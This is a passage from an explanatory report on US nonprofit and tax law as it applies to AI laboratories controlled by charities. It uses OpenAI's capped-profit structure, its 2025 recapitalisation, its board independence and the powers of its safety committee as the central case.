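- A researcher who has only ever worked for OpenAI Group is not a covered employee, so the company can pay $10 million without owing this tax.
- A researcher who worked for the charity before 2026 but was never among its five best-paid employees is not covered either, unless the charity employs them again.
- Those who were among the top five in 2017 or later remain covered for life. The 2018 list appears to include Schulman, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor, Diederik Kingma and Amodei. OpenAI Group would owe the tax if it paid any of them more than $1 million in a year. Anthropic's pay to Amodei does not count, because Anthropic is not related to the charity.

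Altman would not qualify for the first exception based on the hours in the 2024 return, which lists an average week of five hours for the charity and 35 for related companies, or 12.5 percent of his time on the charity. No tax would be due at his reported salary. But if OpenAI Group gave him ordinary shares as pay and $1 billion worth vested in one year, the tax would be about $210 million. The IRS has asked for comments on whether the exceptions should apply to a charity's officers at all, so the final rules could matter a great deal to OpenAI.

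OpenAI's charity answered "No" on its 2024 return when asked whether it owed this tax. A related company reports its own share separately, so the business may still have owed some.

### Selling a laboratory to its insiders

The same law governs the sale of a laboratory's models, patents or shares. Fair market value is the price that a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree on, with neither under pressure. The regulation accepts independent appraisals and offers from open, competitive bidding as evidence of that value, but a price that insiders set themselves is weak evidence.

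Suppose a laboratory sells a model for $50 million to a company in which its founder owns 40 percent, and appraisals put the model's value at $80 million. The excess benefit is $30 million. The company would owe $7.5 million in tax. It would also have to pay the laboratory the $30 million plus interest, or face a further tax of $60 million. If the laboratory agreed, the company could return the model instead, but it would get credit only for the model's value on the day of the sale or the day of its return, whichever was lower. This rule protects the laboratory if the model has become obsolete. The directors who knowingly approved the sale would owe no more than $20,000 between them.

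The founder could not avoid section 4958 by dropping the charity's exemption first, because the section also covers organisations that were exempt at any time in the previous five years. The IRS may also revoke the exemption. The Congressional Research Service cites a case in which the sale of a Florida psychiatric hospital to its own board members for far less than it was worth amounted to inurement.

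Section 4958 has a large gap because it applies only when an insider gains. If a board sold a model for less than it was worth to an outside investor with no influence over the charity, the investor would owe nothing under section 4958. The IRS would have to rely on the wider ban on private benefit, and the state attorney general would have to rely on the directors' duties.

This gap matters for deals like OpenAI's recapitalisation, which removed the caps on investors' profits. Most of the people who gained were probably outsiders or ordinary employees. But if an insider who held profits interests received more than they gave up, the difference could in principle be an excess benefit. To show that, the IRS would have to value the old capped interests, the new shares and everything the charity received in exchange, which would be extremely hard.

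Requiring a fair price also does little to protect the charity's mission. Aprill and colleagues note that, under federal tax law, OpenAI's charity could sell its assets at fair market value and pass the proceeds to another charity. The buyer could be a company with no interest in safety. Section 4958 protects a charity's money, but it largely leaves the decision to give up control of a dangerous technology to the directors and state regulators.

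### Musk's bid of $97.4 billion

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, including its control of OpenAI's business. The board unanimously refused. In his lawsuit, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped its conversion to a for-profit structure.

The bid put a public price on the charity's assets. Any director who later agreed to give up control for, say, $40 billion would have had to explain why that was fair when someone had offered more than twice as much. This also made the bid useful evidence for the attorneys general.

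Musk's offer did not establish the market price, though, because it was a single unsolicited bid with no competitive bidding. He also owned a rival AI company, so the price may have included the value of taking over a competitor, and he may have wanted to make the conversion more expensive. Since the board refused, nobody found out whether the investors would have paid the full amount after examining OpenAI's accounts.

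The bid is also hard to compare with what the charity received eight months later, because the value of a fast-growing company can change a lot in that time. OpenAI itself estimated that the charity's new shares were worth about $130 billion, a third more than Musk's offer, and the charity kept control of the company's board. On those figures, the charity did better by refusing, but a fair test would value both deals on the same date and price control separately.

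The directors had no duty under section 4958 to accept even a generous offer, because the section applies only to deals that a charity makes. They could reasonably have refused $97.4 billion, or twice that, if they thought Musk would handle the technology less safely. If they had accepted, Musk would probably not have counted as an insider, because he left the board in February 2018, seven years before the bid, and the five-year rule would not have covered his time as a director.

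### Complaints and enforcement

Anyone can report a charity to the IRS, but tax confidentiality generally prevents the agency from telling the complainant whether it has opened an investigation or what it found. A complaint about OpenAI's directors could therefore lead to an audit or to nothing without the public knowing which. OpenAI's 2024 return, which Altman signed under penalty of perjury, reports no excess benefit transactions that year and no previously undisclosed ones from earlier years, but this is the charity's own judgement of its deals.

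Court cases show that the IRS can prove an excess benefit more easily when an insider takes money directly than when the dispute is over valuation. In *Farr v. Commissioner* (2018), the excess benefits were cash withdrawals and personal purchases from an organisation's bank account, so nobody had to estimate a fair value. In *Caracci v. Commissioner* (2006), the dispute was over what a business was worth, and the appeals court accepted the taxpayers' valuation and found no excess benefit. A case about an AI company's equity would be much more like *Caracci*, but with larger sums and less reliable comparisons.

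Bills in Congress in 2014 and 2017 would have taxed the charity itself at 10 percent of the excess unless it had taken reasonable precautions, and would have weakened the protection that managers get from professional advice. They were also meant to end the presumption that follows from the three steps. Taxing the charity would give boards a stronger reason to be careful, but it would also take money from research after an insider had already taken too much. A higher cap on the managers' tax would be better targeted. At 10 percent with no cap, the directors who knowingly approved the $30 million underpricing would owe $3 million in total instead of $20,000.

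## When a charity controls an AI company with outside investors

Most investors in an AI company controlled by a charity are outsiders to the charity, so the relevant limit is the ban on private benefit, which requires their profit to be incidental to the charity's purpose. When investors have put in billions of dollars and want a return, whether their profit is incidental depends mainly on who controls the business.

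### Why a laboratory creates a company

A charity has no shares to sell to investors. By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought that building artificial general intelligence would take more capital than donors could supply, according to the court order in *Elon Musk, et al. v. Samuel Altman, et al* (2026). Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in 2019, was more than seven times all the gifts OpenAI's charity reported for 2016 to 2020.

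A taxable subsidiary can raise such sums by selling shares. Levitt and Chiodini add in *Taking Care of Business* that a subsidiary shields the charity's other assets from lawsuits and discloses less about itself than a charity must. It can also take over commercial work that might otherwise grow large enough to threaten the charity's exemption. The law sets no percentage at which that happens, so cautious charities tend to move the work to a subsidiary early.

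The charity must receive fair value for what it contributes. If the charity contributes a model worth $60 million and investors contribute $40 million in cash, the charity should own about 60 percent of the company. If it took 40 percent, it would be giving the investors $20 million of charitable assets.

### The two hospitals and the university

Most of the law on shared ownership concerns hospitals. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) compares two imaginary nonprofit hospitals, each of which puts all its operating assets into a company it owns jointly with a for-profit chain. Under the ruling, the venture has to further a charitable purpose and let the charity act exclusively for that purpose and "only incidentally" for the benefit of its partner.

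The first hospital keeps its exemption. It chooses three of the company's five directors, and the company's documents require them to put the community's health before profit. An unrelated firm manages the hospital on reasonable terms. The second hospital loses its exemption, even though it received a fair share of the company and its returns are proportional to that share. It chooses only three of six directors, and the documents don't require them to put the community's health before profit. A subsidiary of the chain runs the hospital and can renew its own contract.

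The for-profit partner in the first case also collects its full share of the profits, which could be large. The IRS still treats this benefit as incidental because the charity can ensure that health care comes first. The requirement that private benefit be "incidental" therefore limits investors' returns much less than the word suggests.

Six years later, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* (2004) approved a venture with an evenly split board. A university and a video company each owned half of a business that trained schoolteachers remotely. The university kept its exemption because the venture was an insubstantial part of its work. It also owed no tax on its share of the income, largely because it alone approved the curriculum, materials and instructors. Mondaq's *Court Decision and IRS Revenue Ruling Provide Additional Support* describes the ruling as the IRS's first explicit recognition that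 a charity does not always need a majority of the votes.

A laboratory with one small commercial venture might rely on the university's example if it kept the sole right to set safety tests and approve releases. A laboratory that moves all its research into a company more closely resembles the hospitals, and would need majority control or something very close to it.

### Formal and effective control

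The leading appellate case is the Fifth Circuit's *St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003). In 1996 St. David's, a nonprofit hospital group in Austin, Texas, was short of money and put all its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, a national for-profit chain. After an audit, the IRS decided that St. David's had given up control and should pay tax.

St. David's argued that the court should look at what the partnership did. Its hospitals gave free emergency care and treated people who could not pay. The judges did not doubt the value of this work, but they held that control mattered more. A court presumes that a venture serves private parties' interest in profit if they have "either formal or effective control", and that it serves the charity's purposes if the charity keeps control.

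St. David's had real powers on paper. It chose half the board, could block any board decision and could dismiss the chief executive. The court doubted that this was enough, for several reasons:

- St. David's could veto proposals but could not start anything without HCA's agreement.
- An HCA subsidiary managed the hospitals under a contract that could run until 2050.
- The chief executive apparently failed to produce a required report on charity care for 1996, and St. David's did not claim to have punished anyone for it.
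- St. David's could ask to dissolve the partnership in some circumstances, but neither partner could then compete in Austin for two years. HCA had hospitals elsewhere, while St. David's would in effect have ceased to exist.

The court sent the case back for trial. In March 2004, although St. David's owned only 45.9 percent of the partnership, a jury found in its favor without giving reasons, as Mondaq's *Federal Jury Issues Taxpayer Favored Ruling in Whole Hospital Joint Venture* reports. In the earlier *Redlands* case, a charity lost in the Tax Court and again on appeal. Like St. David's, it could block its partner's proposals but not carry out its own, and an affiliate of the partner held a management contract of at least 15 years.

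Control is a sensible test because a tax examiner can check who appoints a board much more easily than whether a hospital or an AI model benefits humanity. But a right to appoint directors gives a charity little control if it depends too heavily on its partner to use that right. The Fifth Circuit recognized that this problem begins in the first negotiations, when a charity that needs money may accept most of its richer partner's demands. An AI laboratory that cannot train its next model without one investor's computers is in much the same position as St. David's.

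### Partnerships and corporations

The hospital rulings apply to partnerships, including limited liability companies (LLCs) taxed as partnerships. A partnership pays no income tax. Its partners pay tax on their shares of its income, and the IRS attributes its activities to them. The IRS therefore treats a charity that is a partner in an AI business as running that business when it evaluates the charity's exemption.

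A corporation is a separate taxpayer. *For-Profit Subsidiaries of Tax-Exempt Organizations*, a 1986 IRS training text, explains that if a subsidiary has a real business purpose, the IRS cannot normally attribute its activities to its parent charity unless there is "clear and convincing evidence" that the subsidiary is really an arm of the charity. The text mentions evidence that the parent takes part in day-to-day management, that the subsidiary's board has no independence, or that the two do not deal with each other at arm's length.

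A charity that wants to make AI safe might review every training run at its subsidiary and tell the subsidiary's board which models to release. That control counts in the charity's favor under the hospital cases. It is also evidence that the subsidiary is not separate from the charity. This evidence does no harm if the subsidiary's work is itself charitable, but if the work is mostly commercial, the charity could lose its exemption.

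An LLC can choose to be taxed as a corporation while remaining an LLC under state law. A charity can therefore use a contract to keep the right to manage the company, as an LLC allows, even though the company is taxed as a corporation.

### The tax on unrelated business

Congress began taxing charities' unrelated business income in 1950 to stop charities from using their exemption to undercut taxable competitors. The tax applies to a business that a charity carries on regularly and that is not substantially related to its purpose. To be related, the business activity itself must contribute importantly to that purpose. Needing the money or spending the profit on that purpose is not enough. For example, a laboratory that sold ordinary chatbot subscriptions could not make that business related by spending the proceeds on alignment research.

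Suppose a laboratory owns 30 percent of a venture that earns $100 million from unrelated sales and reinvests all of it. Both the laboratory and a corporate venture would pay tax at 21 percent.

| | Venture taxed as a partnership | Venture taxed as a corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax the venture pays | None | $21 million |
| Tax the laboratory pays | $6.3 million | None |
| Cash the laboratory receives | None | None |
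| Activities attributed to the laboratory | Yes | Usually not |

The tax on the laboratory's share is $6.3 million either way, since 30 percent of $21 million is also $6.3 million. As a partner, however, the laboratory must pay the tax on its share of the income itself, even if the venture distributes nothing. If the business were substantially related to the laboratory's purpose, the partnership would save it the $6.3 million. Investors also have a reason to prefer a partnership, because a corporation's profits are taxed once in the company and again when shareholders receive dividends.

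A charity normally pays no tax on dividends from a subsidiary or on the gain from selling its shares. The subsidiary can deduct interest, rent and royalties, but not dividends. Without a special rule, it could pay its whole profit to the charity as a royalty for using a model, and nobody would owe any tax. Congress closed this loophole in 1969. A charity that owns more than half of a subsidiary now owes tax on these deductible payments to the extent that they reduce the subsidiary's unrelated income.

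### OpenAI's structure from 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit limited partnership, OpenAI LP. Afterwards it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the charity had developed into the for-profit business, according to the order in *Elon Musk, et al. v. Samuel Altman, et al.* The charity kept control through a wholly owned company that served as general partner, the partner with the power to manage.

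Investors' returns were capped. Microsoft's agreements show how much the caps allowed:

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |

The charity had planned for the multiple to fall as OpenAI became less risky, and it did. But the 2023 cap was to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025. If the increases compounded and Microsoft had taken nothing out, the cap would have reached $215 billion by January 2031, more than 21 times the investment. A cap that grows this fast limits an investor's returns only if the business does extraordinarily well.

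OpenAI's charity would share in the partnership's profits only after investors and staff had reached their overall profit cap, which an OpenAI witness put "north of $250 billion". The hypothetical hospitals and the university, by contrast, all received returns in proportion to their contributions. OpenAI's charity contributed nearly everything it had built and in return received a claim that would pay nothing unless the business became one of the most profitable in history.

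That claim may still have been fair value, since in 2019 OpenAI had little revenue, investors could lose everything, and the charity kept control. Returns of 20 times the investment are also less surprising for a venture that will probably fail. But the order of payment is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors' gains were incidental, unless the charity's control is enough by itself to make them incidental.

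Microsoft also gained influence by contract. In 2019 it became the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to both the charity and the partnership. It also received an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one model, and OpenAI could not make that model open source during the year. In a 1979 case that the IRS cites in its hospital ruling, companies with no formal control over a nonprofit used contracts to turn it into their "instrument", and the nonprofit did not qualify for exemption. Microsoft's position was weaker than theirs, but notes of an October 2020 meeting of its executives include the words "we are effectively owning", apparently about OpenAI.

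### How the structure looked to tax scholars in 2024

In January 2024, before most of these terms were public, Aprill and colleagues judged that OpenAI had painstakingly designed the structure to protect the charity's tax exemption. By then the partnership owned most of an LLC, and Microsoft held the other 49 percent. A company wholly owned by the charity managed both the partnership and the LLC.

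Aprill and colleagues reasoned that the LLC, which had chosen to be taxed as a corporation, acted as a "blocker" that stopped unrelated income from reaching the charity. The partnership had no such protection, but they thought that because the charity controlled it, a court would presume under *St. David's* that the partnership furthered charitable purposes. According to the charity's tax return, the partnership agreement put those purposes ahead of profit, barred anything that would endanger the exemption and required dealings with the charity to be at arm's length or better. Investors also signed documents warning them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Since the return did not list the LLC as a controlled entity, Aprill and colleagues inferred that the charity's interest in it was 50 percent or less. If so, royalties from the LLC would have escaped the special tax.

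This was a strong case on paper, and stronger than St. David's own, because OpenAI's charity shared formal control with no one. The case was weaker on effective control. Aprill and colleagues themselves thought Sam Altman had amassed so much power that he, rather than the board, was in charge. They also saw a risk that the business would pursue profit without any clear event that a regulator could challenge. A hospital must report how many poor patients it treats, but no comparable figure shows whether an AI company has put humanity first.

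### The 2022 planning document

OpenAI's leaders had been less confident than the scholars. In February 2022, Altman shared plans with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI and address the difficulties of having a nonprofit control an LLC "as we become a more commercial effort". One objective of the plan, quoted in the court order, was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk".

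At first sight, this seems to reverse the rule in the hospital cases, where a charity can keep its exemption while its partner profits only if the charity keeps control. If OpenAI's charity had stayed in the partnership as its main activity and handed control to investors, its position would have resembled the second hospital's.

The objective makes sense if the charity was also to become an ordinary shareholder. The law gives a charity two fairly safe positions. It can control a business firmly and make it put the charitable purpose first, or it can hold shares in a separate corporation as an investment and answer only for its own conduct. The risk is greater between these positions, when a charity controls a business that is becoming steadily more commercial. OpenAI could have reduced that risk by making the business less commercial or by strengthening the charity's control, but the option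 that suited investors was for the charity to step back.

A doctrine meant to protect charity therefore gave OpenAI a reason to loosen charitable control. It is uncertain how much this reason influenced the company. Reducing the private-benefit risk was one objective in a plan whose stated purpose was commercial, and Altman was presenting the plan to an investor that stood to gain from a weaker nonprofit. A company may also cite tax risk to justify a change it wants for other reasons. The charity kept formal control after 2022, so the risk evidently did not force the change. Musk's lawsuit failed because it was filed too late, so it did not settle what the document meant.

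It is still good evidence that people at OpenAI saw the tension before ChatGPT made the business famous. As the company became more valuable, it became harder to describe investors' gains as a side effect, and the charity's control looked increasingly like a tax risk as well as a safeguard.

### What changed for tax in 2025

OpenAI (2025) described the change from an LLC to a public benefit corporation in a May letter to California's attorney general. The change had limited tax effects because the LLC already paid tax as a corporation. The main difference is that the charity now holds shares directly instead of through a partnership whose activities the IRS could attribute to it.

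The recapitalisation also replaced the old order of payment. The table compares what the charity would receive under each arrangement. It assumes that the old cap was exactly $250 billion, that the charity got everything above it, and that the charity's stake stays at 26 percent.

| Total paid to all owners | Charity, old terms | Charity, 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
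| $250 billion | $0 | $65 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

The charity does better under the new terms below about $338 billion and worse above it. The new arrangement is closer to the first hospital's because every owner shares gains proportionally from the first dollar. But it removes the caps, which were designed for the case in which OpenAI comes to dominate the economy.

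Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* argues that the plan turned the nonprofit from an active manager into "a shareholder with hiring and firing powers". That distance is useful for tax purposes because it makes the company look more like a separate business, but it is at least partly a loss for safety. The attorneys general did negotiate conditions on safety and the use of charitable assets, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

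The separation is also incomplete, because nearly all the foundation's directors sit on the company's board. Levitt and Chiodini advise against complete overlap because it makes it unclear whom the directors are acting for. The IRS would still need clear and convincing evidence to attribute the company's work to the foundation, and would then have to show that the work was not charitable. The risk looks small, but it would grow if the foundation intervened more often.

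The foundation should owe no tax on dividends or on gains from selling shares. Royalties or interest from the company could be taxable. The foundation owns only about a quarter of the company by value, but the statute also measures ownership by votes, and the foundation alone appoints the directors.

### A university that kept its own work

Universities have much less legal trouble creating companies. *Exempt University's For‐Profit Subsidiary's Operations Held Not Attributable for Tax Law Purposes* describes a university that set up a subsidiary partly to "attract and retain key employees" with equity, much as OpenAI did. The IRS ruled that owning the subsidiary would not affect the university's tax exemption, because the subsidiary was a separate legal entity with its own management and a real business purpose.

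The university still had students to teach and research to do, so its exemption did not depend on whether its subsidiary was charitable. OpenAI's charity gave up that advantage in 2019, when it moved out its staff and nearly all its inventions. If the IRS treats the company as separate from the charity, the charity has to justify its exemption mainly by its grants and by how it uses its control of the company.

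An AI laboratory could follow the university more closely by keeping its safety researchers and its models in the charity and licensing the models to a company. If the charity owned most of the company and received $100 million a year in royalties from unrelated sales, it would owe up to $21 million in tax. But it could refuse to license a model it thought dangerous without persuading the company's board. Investors might well refuse to put billions into a company that did not own its main product, so this arrangement would probably work better for a modest laboratory than for one trying to build the largest models.

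## Who may sit on the board, and what independence has done

The OpenAI Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors and stop the release of a model. These powers protect the mission only if the board's members are willing to put the mission ahead of the company. Federal tax law leaves the choice of those members almost entirely to the charity.

### Where federal law creates pressure

Section 501(c)(3) does not require a public charity to have a majority of independent directors. A founder, the founder's spouse and a major donor could make up a laboratory's whole board, and Delaware's corporate law requires only one director. A small, close-knit board does not break any rule by itself, though the IRS may ask harder questions about private benefit when the charity applies for exemption.

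Charities must report each year, on Form 990, how many of their voting directors are independent, but a low number carries no penalty. The form also covers conflict of interest policies and similar safeguards, which, according to the form, the tax code does not require. Pressure comes instead from donors and journalists, who can read the answers. Two other rules reward independence without requiring it. Disinterested directors can secure the presumption that an insider's pay is reasonable, and a representative board helps a charity that relies on the 10 percent fallback test.

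The firmest federal limit bars large donors, their families and their companies from controlling a supporting organisation, such as the Future of Life Institute. Under the Treasury's regulations, they have control if together they hold at least half of the board's votes or can veto its decisions. A seven-member board can therefore include up to three of them, and a six-member board up to two. In a 1980 ruling, the IRS also counted two employees of a donor's company who sat with the donor on a four-member board, and concluded that the donor indirectly controlled it.

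The limit keeps donors in the minority but does not make the board independent of the supported charity. The institute qualifies partly because its board overlaps with the Future of Life Foundation's, and critics object to this kind of overlap at OpenAI.

### California's 49 percent limit

California is stricter with its own charities. Under section 5227 of its Corporations Code, no more than 49 percent of a nonprofit public benefit corporation's directors may be "interested persons", meaning people the charity has paid within the past 12 months for work other than serving as a director, and their close relatives, including in-laws. A nine-member board can therefore have at most four. If a board breaks the limit, its decisions remain valid.

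The 49 percent limit applies to charities incorporated under California's nonprofit law, such as the Mozilla Foundation. It does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, which has its headquarters in San Francisco but is a Delaware corporation. A laboratory in Berkeley can likewise avoid the limit by incorporating in Delaware. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with OpenAI, asserts authority over out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, but it applies Delaware law to the duties of OpenAI's directors.

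The limit would hardly have constrained OpenAI. The charity itself paid none of its nine directors in 2024. Sam Altman's salary as chief executive came from related companies, and the statute refers to people paid by "the corporation", so on a literal reading even he would not count as an interested person.

### What "independent" means

The IRS's instructions for Form 990 use a different definition. A director is independent if:

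- the director is not a paid officer or employee of the charity or a related organisation;
- the director received no more than $10,000 from them for other work, apart from reasonable fees for serving on the board;
- neither the director nor a relative had a dealing with them of the kind and size that charities must disclose on Schedule L, the form's list of transactions with insiders.

This definition rules out employees and contractors, but not directors who depend on the organisation in several other ways. Donors count as independent however much they give, as do former employees and friends of the chief executive. Schedule L covers a company's dealings only if insiders own more than 35 percent of it, so a director who runs one of OpenAI's large customers but owns a tenth of that business could still count as independent. Directors can also sit on the board of a company the charity controls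 and remain independent.

OpenAI counted eight of its nine directors as independent at the end of 2024, presumably all but Altman. The other eight received about $971,000 in fees that year, all of it from related companies they were responsible for overseeing. OpenAI evidently treated the money as ordinary directors' fees, which the definition of independence still allows.

The count also describes a single date. Fidji Simo was a director at the end of 2024 and presumably one of the eight. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that Simo sat on the board while it pursued the restructuring and then became OpenAI's chief executive of applications. Simo was already an executive when Altman signed the return in November 2025.

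The end-of-2024 count predates October 2025, when every director of the charity except Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the new board of the company, OpenAI Group. The California agreement requires a majority of the company's board, but not of the charity's, to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and they may have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. This test rules out more relationships than the tax definition does, but the company's board decides who meets it, and the agreement does not bar directors from deciding whether they themselves are independent.

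The three definitions give different answers for the same people:

| Director | Independent on the 2024 return? | Independent under the 2025 agreement? | Sits only on the charity's board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Presumably not | No | No |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Presumably yes | Yes, according to OpenAI | No |
| Zico Kolter, chair of the safety committee | Presumably yes | Not on the company's board | Yes |

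Critics dispute some of OpenAI's judgments about which directors are independent. When the new structure began, Obsolete argued that four of the company's eight directors plausibly failed the test. Altman is an employee, and Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its growth. If Obsolete was right, only four directors were independent, one short of a majority.

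In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards (Dina 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain objects that both men run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to be featured on its website. Adding them to the earlier four directors who are not clearly independent would leave only three of nine who are.

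That count is probably too harsh. Many large companies buy AI services, and excluding the head of every customer would rule out many experienced executives. A personal stake in a supplier is a more serious conflict. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras while Altman and D'Angelo held shares in it. OpenAI lists D'Angelo as an independent director. Under the tax definition, such a stake would probably matter only if insiders held more than 35 percent of Cerebras.

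### Open Philanthropy's seat

A donor can also bargain for a seat on the board. Open Philanthropy's three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 included a seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. In its published account of the grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money.

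Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was a researcher at OpenAI. Dario and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Outsiders could use this disclosure to judge the arrangement, which they could not have done from a number on a tax return.

Federal law allows a public charity to give a donor a board seat in this way. If the whole grant arrived by the end of 2020, it made up 22.5 percent of OpenAI's support for 2016 to 2020. A funder of that size would count towards the limit on donor control at a supporting organisation, but no such limit applied to OpenAI.

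There is a good case for giving a funder a seat on the board. A funder who cares about safety can learn much more there than from an annual report, and can object before a decision is final. But a director who represents a donor may put the donor's priorities first, or may avoid criticising a laboratory whose success would justify the grant.

Open Philanthropy's grant soon gave it little leverage over OpenAI. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, 33 times the entire grant, so a threat to withhold $10 million a year would have mattered much less than in 2017. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI created its for-profit arm, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether he improved its terms.

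Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Dario and Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic. That September, OpenAI appointed Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who had worked at Open Philanthropy (OpenAI, 2021).

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the charity's board had three members who worked for OpenAI (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three who did not (Toner, D'Angelo and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley). The outsiders needed a fourth vote for a majority, and on 17 November Sutskever joined them in dismissing Altman, who they said had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

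The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but the people and companies OpenAI depended on did not support the decision. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Sutskever changed sides. Within five days OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined.

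WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to review the episode, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

The directors weakened their position by explaining so little in public. A fuller explanation still might not have been enough, because staff held equity and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The outside directors also depended on management for information, and Toner later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Their independence from management let them act against Altman but gave them no way to keep the laboratory running without him.

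### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have removed the charity's control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware persuaded OpenAI to keep the charity in control, and each negotiated terms before agreeing not to object. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

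The first term protects the Foundation's power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors as long as the Foundation holds its Class N stock. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares with the right to vote for directors.

Shareholders have a limited power of their own. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), they can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each ordinary share has one vote and the threshold is two thirds of all shares, the Foundation's 26 percent makes this difficult:

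```
votes needed                           66.7%
votes held by others                   74.0%
share of the others that must agree    66.7 / 74.0 = 90%
```

At the time of the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent and shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation held 47 percent, so those shareholders could not remove a director without Microsoft's support. Even if they removed one, the Foundation would choose the replacement. But if the Foundation sold most of its shares to fund grants and kept only 10 percent, 74 percent of the other votes would be enough to remove a director. The Foundation would keep its Class N stock but find it harder to protect a director whom investors disliked.

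The second term requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, but these directors may not. It is hard to tell what counts as a safety decision. The rule covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does in its official role, but it does not expressly cover lobbying, and OpenAI has not published a full definition. Opposing a safety bill could affect public safety as much as releasing a model, yet the company might treat the decision to oppose it as ordinary business.

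The third term protects the committee's powers. The committee remains part of the charity, and the company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. It can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same regular information as the directors. This access partly addresses the 2023 board's lack of information.

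The agreement also lets the Foundation use whatever company staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what it reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee lacks support, it is therefore hard to blame the company alone, because the Foundation can demand staff from the company or pay for its own.

At least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board. OpenAI had a year to arrange for the second such director.

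California can sue OpenAI in San Francisco over these promises, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the attorneys general did not get a general veto. The agreement lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock, and with it control of the company. Most of the directors making that decision would also be directors of the company. California would presumably receive 21 days' notice, since the notice rule covers a change of control, and would then have to persuade a court to intervene.

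### The safety committee's record

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members. In September, Altman left the committee, Kolter became chair, and the board gave the committee power to oversee releases. The 2025 agreements preserved powers the committee already had and added the attorneys general as enforcers.

The best public evidence of how the committee has used its authority comes from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more information or data before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

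The two formal delays are meaningful evidence that the committee does more than approve what management proposes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen had called the charity's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the company. The delays and the failed dismissal of Altman weaken that claim.

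However, the testimony does not show how strict the committee is. Kolter's quoted remarks do not give the models' names, the length of the delays, the risks involved, or whether the delays came before or after the restructuring. A two-day wait for a missing test result would be very different from a three-month wait that made OpenAI lose a lead over a competitor. The lack of resistance might mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything that would seriously set the company back.

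A delay is also much easier to sustain than a dismissal, because staff and investors are unlikely to revolt over a model that arrives a few weeks late. The committee's powers may therefore be more useful in practice than the power to dismiss the chief executive, as long as it uses them early and often enough that a delay seems normal.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments:

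| Judgement | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partly compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

It considered five commitments fulfilled, including the power to halt releases. The three possible breaches concerned putting the mission first in safety decisions, giving the charity enough resources and having a majority of independent directors on the company's board. The many presumptions are also a problem because they show how little outsiders can check.

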